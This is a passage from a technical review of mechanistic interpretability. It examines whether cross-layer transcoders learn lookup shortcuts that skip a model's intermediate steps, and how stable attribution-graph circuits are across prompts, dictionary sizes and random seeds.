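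In the CLT, the inputs lead directly to $i$, but an experiment on the original network contradicts this. If a researcher removes $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before they reach the second MLP, $i$ is always 0. The CLT's first-layer features read only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, so they would still predict $i = 1$ in the true cases. Replacement and completeness scores can't reveal this problem, because a CLT that makes no errors gets a perfect score on both.

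The example also weakens a common reason for trusting transcoders. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares them to sorting programs. Two programs that must have the same memory contents after every operation are probably running the same algorithm. Transcoders similarly must match the model after each MLP, which limits how far their mechanisms can diverge from the model's. But a CLT doesn't have to compute each state from the one before. In the XOR network, it matches both states exactly while computing both from the original inputs.

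### Why training favours the shortcut

On an input that makes the expression true, a faithful set of transcoders needs three active features: one for each of the two pairs that differ and one for the final result. The lookup feature replaces all three, so using it is sparser. Because it is already active, having it write to another layer adds little to the sparsity penalty.

If the penalty is proportional to decoder length, a feature that writes equally to 16 layers is penalised $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times as much as one that writes to a single layer when its decoders are penalised together, and 16 times as much when they are penalised separately. As with crosscoders, separate penalties therefore remove the advantage of sharing a feature across layers.

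Lange and colleagues considered separate penalties the most promising remedy to try soon. However, they made little difference in the Qwen3 trial by Hansen, probably because tanh levels off with either measure of length. Take an activation of 1, a decoder length of 0.5 at each layer and the constant $c = 4$. Leaving out $\lambda$, the penalties are:

| Features | Joint length | Separate lengths |
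|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to 1 layer | tanh(2) = 0.96 | tanh(2) = 0.96 |
| One feature writing to 16 layers | tanh(8) = 1.00 | tanh(32) = 1.00 |
| 16 features writing to 1 layer each | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Fifteen additional decoder directions add 0.04 to the penalty in both columns, whereas 15 additional features add more than 14. Hansen suggested adding a loss term that penalises decoder lengths directly. His result concerns only the number of active features per layer, and he didn't report whether separate penalties made the circuits more faithful.

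TopK fixes the number of active features and does not penalize extra decoder directions. Extra directions can even help a feature become active, because *Cross-Layer TopK* includes joint decoder length when ranking features. A feature that writes equally to 16 layers scores four times as high as one with the same activation that writes to a single layer.

The size of the dictionary should limit these shortcuts, because replacing several steps with one usually takes more features. If the network had to check $n$ pairs instead of two, the two-step method would need $2n + 1$ neurons, while a table with one feature for every true combination would need $2^n$ features. For 20 pairs, that is 41 neurons compared with more than a million features. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for much of what a language model does, and they expect only part of the computation to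 collapse into early layers.

### More activity in early layers

If CLTs shift computation to earlier layers, their features should be concentrated there. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. They aimed for 12 to 15 active features per layer. To make the comparison fair, they trained the PLTs together with a single loss summed over all layers, as for a CLT.

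The CLT had far more active features in the first layer than in later layers, often over three times as many, while the PLTs had a similar number in every layer. The model's activations are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the dictionaries.

A CLT is supposed to represent a lasting concept once, at the layer where it first appears, which shifts features toward earlier layers even if the CLT skips no steps. The pattern also isn't universal. In the Qwen3-8B CLTs described earlier, the number of active features peaked in the middle of the model.

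In a second experiment, the researchers compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with the CLT released by Hanna and Piotrowski and with per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. They used equal numbers of memorised passages (such as software licences), hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. The text gives a total of 60 prompts, but the chart's caption gives 45. For each graph, they added up the positive edges from each layer's features to measure how much of the contribution to the most likely next token came from the early layers.

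The total grew at a roughly constant rate from the first layer to the last with PLTs, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

Part of this difference arises because an edge from an early CLT feature adds up what the feature writes at as many as 26 layers, while a PLT edge counts only one. In this CLT and one for Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most features that didn't resemble a neuron had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in layers after the one they read. For comparison, a feature that writes equally to 16 layers has 15/16, or 94%, in the later ones. Even a perfectly faithful CLT would therefore give early features larger edges than PLTs do. The two dictionaries also differ in more than sharing, since different groups trained them with different methods.

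Still, the concentration is extreme. If a model computes new results in its middle layers, the features for those results should contribute something. Other studies have found such features in CLTs, including the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the state features that Birardi and Paulo used to change Gemma 2 2B's answers. CLTs evidently keep some intermediate steps, but nobody has measured what share they lose.

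### Grammar or memory in a software licence

Lange and colleagues also found a text for which the two methods give different explanations. The MIT licence, which is common in open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features in late layers produce this word. The first group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale", and gets its input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and from the particular words of the MIT licence. The second group is active on lists of present-tense verbs, promotes verbs in that form, and gets its input from the verbs in the list. On this account, the model uses ordinary grammar even in a memorised passage, and adds some memorised information to select the exact word.

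The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that fires on exactly the commas in this one list of verbs. But these features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. An analyst with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the whole sequence.

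They then tested whether the missing features mean anything outside the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. Multiplying the features' activations by −0.7 changed the prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence with a similar list, the same change shifted predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

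These interventions are good evidence that the features affect verb forms in more than one text. But they don't prove that the rest of the PLT graph is right, and the features didn't activate on 9 of the 20 prompts where they should have.

There is no ground truth for this case. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may use a shallow lookup here, in which case the CLT would be correct and the extra structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. PLTs can't serve as the reference, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many PLT features match the MLP's local behaviour poorly. A reader of the original post also pointed out that the CLT might have missed just one feature in the middle of the model. Lange and colleagues replied that their theory predicts such omissions, and that they were preparing more cases. One example isn't enough to tell whether CLTs are systematically biased against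 intermediate features or this CLT's dictionary just happened to lack one.

### Transcoders that memorise their training data

The licence is a difficult test for another reason, which applies to PLTs as well. Olah trained a transcoder on a one-layer network that returns the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random data, the transcoder learned these ReLU features almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point whose first three coordinates are 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a new feature that activates on this point and writes all three outputs together. The original network has no such feature and processes the three coordinates separately.

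The incentive is the same as in the XOR network. The faithful method activates three features for the repeated point, while the new method activates only one. Such single features became more common as the point was repeated more often and as the sparsity penalty increased.

The MIT licence appears word for word in a vast number of files, so a transcoder may well be trained on it repeatedly. The CLT feature for commas in the licence's list of verbs looks much like the feature for Olah's repeated data point. The model may have memorised the licence, or only the CLT may have, and the graph would look the same in both cases.

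### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the answers are right?

One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original XOR network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Such inputs would show a practical drawback of the CLT, because researchers want circuits partly to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

One such input for the simplified lookup features above is $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. The first MLP gives $e = 2$ and zeros for the rest, so the second gives $i = 1$. The largest encoder output among the four lookup features is 3, which is below their threshold of 3.5, so they predict $i = 0$. PLTs that copied the five neurons would correctly predict $i = 1$.

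Lange and colleagues liked the idea and thought it could extend to real language models. They connected it with a result they hadn't been able to explain, that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, even though these should be the simplest case for a lookup table. But they didn't accept that agreement on unusual inputs is enough for faithfulness. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A circuit of the first would explain the second wrongly, even though no input could reveal the error.

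The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. The disagreement is partly about what the circuit is for. A difference between the circuit and the model that never affects the model's answers doesn't matter for predicting them, but it does matter for finding out whether the model worked through a problem's intermediate steps or recalled the solution.

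Even in the multiplication example, changing the models' internals would distinguish repeated addition from the school method. Removing an intermediate sum would disrupt repeated addition at a particular point, but the school method might have no equivalent sum to remove.

### Cutting the link between layers

Lange and colleagues recommend a test of this kind for language models. The researcher removes an early layer's output from the input of one later layer but leaves it in place for the rest of the model. The later layer should still write its share if the two layers work in parallel, but its output should change if it depends on the earlier result.

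Removing a neuron altogether wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because it would damage the feature in both. The test is easy in the XOR network, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, many features overlap, so removing one from a layer's input also disturbs others.

It also doesn't distinguish amplification from a change of meaning. An MLP that reads a Copenhagen direction and writes it again depends on the earlier layer just as much as one that reads a Copenhagen direction and writes a Denmark direction. The researcher has to judge whether the later output represents something new.

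A warning sign that is easier to check is a layer where the CLT has hardly any active features, even though removing the layer's neurons makes the model's answer worse. Another is a large difference between the CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt, but it doesn't show which graph is wrong.

### Possible remedies

Besides separate penalties, Lange and colleagues proposed several changes to training, none of which they had tested systematically. One is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, a CLT for an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. A feature could no longer write directly from the start of the model to the end, but it could still skip steps within its allowed range. Even a two-layer limit would allow the shortcut in the XOR network.

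Lindsey and colleagues earlier tried crosscoders with limited windows, but they measured only the loss, which doesn't penalise shortcuts. Their results therefore don't settle whether limiting the window would help, because a narrower window could make the loss worse while making the circuits more faithful.

Another proposal is to penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features, but this could make the CLT learn spurious features in layers that do little.

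Ameisen and colleagues suggested a way to save compute that might also help here. A CLT could learn one linear map from layer to layer for all features, instead of a separate direction for each feature at each later layer. In the XOR network, the first-layer features would then contribute a linear function of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to the second MLP's output. No linear function can give 1 when both pairs differ and 0 when only one does, so the CLT would need a second-layer feature. The effect on real circuits is unknown.

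A more direct approach is to reward transcoders for responding to changes as the model does. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, estimated with random vectors $v$ to keep the cost down:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\big\|^2.$$

This penalty removed the feature for the repeated point, although some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate. A similar penalty at every layer of a CLT should discourage the XOR shortcut. In the true cases, the second MLP responds to changes in $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, while a CLT with no active second-layer features doesn't.

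Olah tested the penalty only on the absolute-value network and warned that a transcoder could get around it by learning features with large weights that are barely active. Matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian includes small effects from those other things, and an interpretable transcoder should leave these effects out.

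Lange and colleagues also suggested rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski later tried something similar with PLTs, adding a term that pulls each feature's directions towards a combination of four neurons. This brought the transcoder's Jacobian closer to the MLP's, but unexplained variance rose by 1.8 percentage points and the replacement model became less accurate. A transcoder trained without this term, but starting from the neurons' own directions, matched the Jacobian slightly better. Neither version shares features across layers, so the experiment does not show whether the same methods would stop a CLT from skipping steps.

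## Do the circuits hold under other prompts, dictionaries and training runs?

A circuit can pass every test on one prompt and still depend on that prompt's wording, the size of the dictionary or the random initialization used in training. It may also fail on text unlike the training data. Researchers have tested some of these four risks more than others, and mostly with dictionaries that cover a single layer.

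### Weights that are the same on every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but part of each edge doesn't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a feature $s$ to affect a later feature $t$. It can write to the residual stream at the position where $t$ reads, attention heads can carry what it writes to another position, or it can act through other features. Only the first has the same strength per unit of activation on every prompt. For a CLT, this strength is the virtual weight

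$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t.$$

In the invented three-layer model, the edge from the layer 1 feature to the layer 3 feature is 1.1, which is an activation of 2 multiplied by a virtual weight of 0.55. On a prompt where the activation is 4, the edge would be 2.2.

A researcher could calculate these weights once to get a wiring diagram for all prompts, but many of its connections would be meaningless. With millions of features in one residual stream, some directions overlap by chance, which is called interference. Two random directions of length one in 2,048 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02, but among 10 million random directions, about three will have a dot product above 0.11 with any given encoder direction. A large weight between two features that never fire together has no effect, but it looks like a real connection from the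 weights alone.

Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to it had no clear relation to games. They also took 1,000 features from their addition graphs and checked which pairs ever fired together on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of the weights, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because the sample may have missed rare texts in which these connections matter.

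### Correcting for interference

One remedy is to scale each weight by how much the two features fire together. The simpler version averages what $i$ contributes to $j$ over many tokens, counting only tokens on which $j$ is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens on which $j$ is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

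$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

Suppose the game feature has activations of 2, 4, 0 and 0 on four tokens, for an average of 1.5. The following numbers are for four invented features with connections to it:

| Feature | Virtual weight | Activations on the four tokens | Average of $a_j a_i$ | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | 0.3 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
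| Tax law | 0.8 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on everything | 0.1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Blocks game names | −0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the meaningless connection from tax law, which had the largest positive weight. For the real game feature, it also removes many unrelated concepts and keeps the connection from a feature for ultimate frisbee.

The last two rows illustrate TWERA's faults. The feature that is active on everything comes first despite having a tiny weight, because the correction depends so heavily on how often features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with high TWERA values. Whenever the blocking feature fires, it keeps the game feature off, so the two are never active together and the blocking feature gets a score of zero. TWERA also leaves out everything attention heads carry between positions.

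The other remedy is to look only at features active in a narrow domain. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 sums. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 get input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This extends the circuit for 36 + 59 to other sums, but the method requires a domain where a researcher can list every input. Outside such domains, they found most connections between features hard to understand.

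Virtual weights exist for both kinds of dictionary, and Dunefsky and colleagues had already used the simpler correction with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues show interference only in their CLT, so it isn't clear which kind has more interference.

### The same question in other words

Birardi and Paulo tested how much a graph depends on its prompt by rewording their factual questions and building the graphs again. They used the public CLT for Gemma 2 2B and five wordings for each state, book, product or painting. The features behaved consistently, with activation patterns that had a stability score above 0.90 in every domain and peaked on the same token 85% to 98% of the time.

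The paper also reports how much the features in two graphs overlap, using the Jaccard index (the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one). The averages range from 0.29 for paintings to 0.47 for US states. These figures seem to compare different states, books or paintings, so they don't isolate the effect of rewording, although the paper presents them as overlaps between wordings. The average for states comes from 1,225 pairs, which is exactly the number of possible pairs among 50 states.

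They are still useful for judging how much of a circuit carries over to a similar question. For states, the overlap was 0.54 in the early layers and 0.29 in the late ones, as expected if the late layers handle the specific answer. The Dallas graph and a matching graph for Oakland shared 148 features. Of these, 119 had the same label in both graphs and carried about half of the total influence. Another 15 were labeled "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. These features probably promote state capitals in general, which an analyst could not have known from the Dallas graph alone.

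Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, also used CLTs, but traced graphs back from linear probes, which are simple classifiers they trained to detect a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. The graphs showed which features raised a probe's score. Graphs for different prompts differed at the periphery but shared a core of features that appeared early and persisted through the network.

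For layer-local dictionaries, the closest evidence comes from changing the examples rather than the wording. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B from contrasting examples and uses them to reduce toxic text and sycophancy. Drawing a new sample of examples gave these overlaps with the first circuit:

| | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Features (Jaccard) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
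| Edges (Jaccard) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Steering vectors (cosine similarity) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The steering vectors, which average the directions of the features in a circuit, hardly changed even when many edges did, and their effect on the model's behaviour was nearly the same. A successful intervention on a group of features is therefore weak evidence that the edges between them would stay the same with different examples.

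Studies of circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, rather than dictionary features, suggest how much variation to expect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing different data did. On one task, the original and reworded circuits shared 75% of their edges, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data and less than 5% for random edges. Renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points.

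*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task and finds average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for the top 5% of edges. Overlap alone doesn't determine whether a circuit transfers to another variant. Two circuits for variants of one task had an overlap of 0.46 but transferred unequally. On the second variant's prompts, the first circuit had a faithfulness of only 39%, compared with 93% for the second circuit. On the first variant's prompts, the second circuit had a faithfulness of 96%, compared with 108% for the first.

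Even when the task stays the same, the circuit found depends on the settings of the circuit-finding method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several settings at once on a task where GPT-2 small has to choose a later year. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

None of these studies compares a CLT with PLTs on the same reworded prompts. CLT graphs may vary less than PLT graphs because their paths are shorter and have fewer places for a feature to drop out. But if a CLT replaces a general step with memorised combinations, as in the XOR network, a small change of wording could activate an entirely different set of features.

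### Larger dictionaries, narrower features

The twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" had no feature in common. Features also became narrower as the CLT grew, which researchers call feature splitting. The training loss explains why this happens. Suppose the model's state before "during" has a part that is always the same and a part that depends on whether the text is about a war, an operation or a football season. A small dictionary may have one "say during" feature and leave the context-dependent part as error. A larger one can have a "during a war" feature that captures both parts. This lowers the error without activating more features and makes the general feature unnecessary.

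Sometimes a general feature remains in the dictionary but stays off for some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, alongside one for the word "lion". If the direction for the first letter is (1, 0) and the direction for everything else about lions is (0, 1), then "lion" is (1, 1). The dictionary can represent it with two active features or with a single "lion" feature that points along (1, 1). Using one feature is sparser and equally accurate, so training pushes the L feature to stay off for "lion". This is called feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case, a feature for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

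Both effects make circuits harder to compare. A graph for a prompt with "lion" might lack the first-letter feature that appears in a graph for "lamp", even if the model handles both words in the same way. Suppressing that feature would also leave "lion" unaffected, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. Grouping the narrow features into supernodes partly solves this, but different members of a group may be active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises.

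A smaller dictionary would split features less but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a solution will need broad and narrow features to coexist. They point to Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small group of features has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and larger groups add detail.

The evidence doesn't show whether sharing features across layers makes splitting better or worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither splitting nor absorption appears by default in the per-layer transcoders they trained, though some of their changes to training can cause both. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs for MLP outputs, but they used a test designed mainly for the residual stream. With the same total number of features, a CLT might split concepts more than PLTs do, because it needs fewer copies of a concept across layers and can use the remaining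 features for finer distinctions.

Some of a dictionary stays the same as it grows. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of increasing size for one late layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, 78% of the layer's neurons had at least one close copy among the features. The share rose to 93% with 256,000 features and was no higher with a million.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A random seed sets the weights from which a dictionary's training starts. If the dictionary's features were the model's own units, two training runs with different seeds should produce the same features.

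Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Because features have no fixed numbering, they paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other. They did this twice, maximizing the average cosine similarity first between encoder directions and then between decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

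For an MLP in Pythia-160M, only 42% of about 32,000 features passed this test. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 30% of 131,000 did. When the Pythia SAE was trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight runs.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap between SAEs, while longer training raised it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than those with TopK. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features recur in GPT-2, but they used the ReLU design and smaller dictionaries.

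Some of the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between features in different layers may exist only because the SAEs had the same starting point. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

Per-layer transcoders have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders for the late layer of Gemma 3 4B and checked which features in one run had a close match in the other:

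| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations | Recurring features that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 32 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of features that recur across seeds. At most dictionary sizes, the majority of these features were copies of single neurons. A researcher who wants nodes that don't depend on the seed could therefore get many of them directly from the neurons, without training a transcoder. This is less true of JumpReLU transcoders, in which Shabalin and Piotrowski found a substantial number of recurring features that aren't copies of neurons.

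### Why the features change

One reason is that training doesn't move some features far from their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder directions of features that copy neurons ended up roughly perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features' encoder directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were still active had turned much further.

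Another reason is that several sets of features can describe the same information equally well, just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that individual SAE features that don't recur across seeds still lie mostly within subspaces that do. The features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The researchers also pooled distinct features from several seeds to build SAEs that were more consistent and explained as much variance.

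Training length may matter more than these results suggest. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15% of the features it classified were stable after 50 million training tokens, compared with 76% after one billion. It also uses measurements from a single run to predict which features will recur in other runs, so a researcher could flag doubtful nodes in a circuit without training the dictionary again. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that changing the training text can affect the learned features more than changing the seed.

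Paulo and Belrose found that features that appeared in both training runs had better explanations on average, but some well-explained features appeared in only one, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur. One of these features fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

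### Would a CLT circuit survive a new seed?

Nobody seems to have published a seed test for CLTs, crosscoders or circuits built from them. The results for SAEs suggest that the exact nodes and edges may change a lot between seeds. If 42% of features recur and the two ends of an edge are independent, both ends will recur for about 18% of edges. This estimate may be too low for a pruned graph, since the features that recur tend to be the ones that matter most for the model's output.

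Sharing features across layers could make circuits more or less consistent between training runs. A CLT feature has to fit the outputs of many MLPs at once, which may leave training less freedom in choosing its direction. But a CLT, unlike a PLT, can represent a concept that persists across layers with a feature that reads at either layer 3 or layer 4. In the XOR network, it could even learn a lookup table instead of the real steps. Two runs might therefore give circuits with different numbers of steps for the same computation.

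Supernodes are more likely than individual features to reappear when the dictionary changes. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of addition features in their 18-layer model and in Haiku, though the smaller model's features were less precise. This evidence is only indirect, because they compared two models rather than two dictionaries for the same model.

A proper test would train two CLTs that differ only in their seed, build graphs for the same prompts and check whether both sets of graphs predict the same intervention results. Training need not take long, since Draye and colleagues trained their GPT-2 CLT in about five hours. But that run used only 209 million tokens, so if CLTs converge as slowly as the SAEs above, many of its features may depend on the seed.

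### Text unlike the training data

On a malware request written in scrambled spelling, error nodes dominated the graph and obscured why Haiku refused. The graph at least makes this failure visible. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with the wrong mechanisms may have large errors on unusual text even if it reconstructs its training data perfectly, so a sudden rise in error can be a useful warning that the mechanisms may be wrong.

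Sharing features across layers can add false contributions to the graph on some prompts. In a story about a character called Paris, a later MLP might not write the direction for France, but the CLT feature for "Paris" described earlier would still add that direction to the MLP's predicted output if it fired. The graph would then contain a false contribution from "Paris" and an error node that cancels it. With PLTs, the later layer's features respond to the residual stream at that layer, so they could stay off.

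But unusual text probably makes missing features more common, and missing features do more damage to the longer paths in PLT graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two methods on ordinary text, so their results don't show which works better on unusual text.

Whether a prompt counts as unusual depends on the dictionary's training data. Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for the 18-layer model only on the kind of text used to pretrain that model. For Haiku, they added text from its later training as an assistant. A CLT trained without conversations might work poorly on an ordinary chat, even if the model handles it easily.

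Error can also vary between ordinary topics. Of the four domains Birardi and Paulo tested, questions about paintings had the highest share of error nodes, at 17%, and the lowest success rate for swapping answers. They think the missing nodes contributed to the failures, but the answers were also harder to change. Each answer was a painter's first name, and a feature that promotes "Claude" for Monet may relate just as much to other people called Claude.
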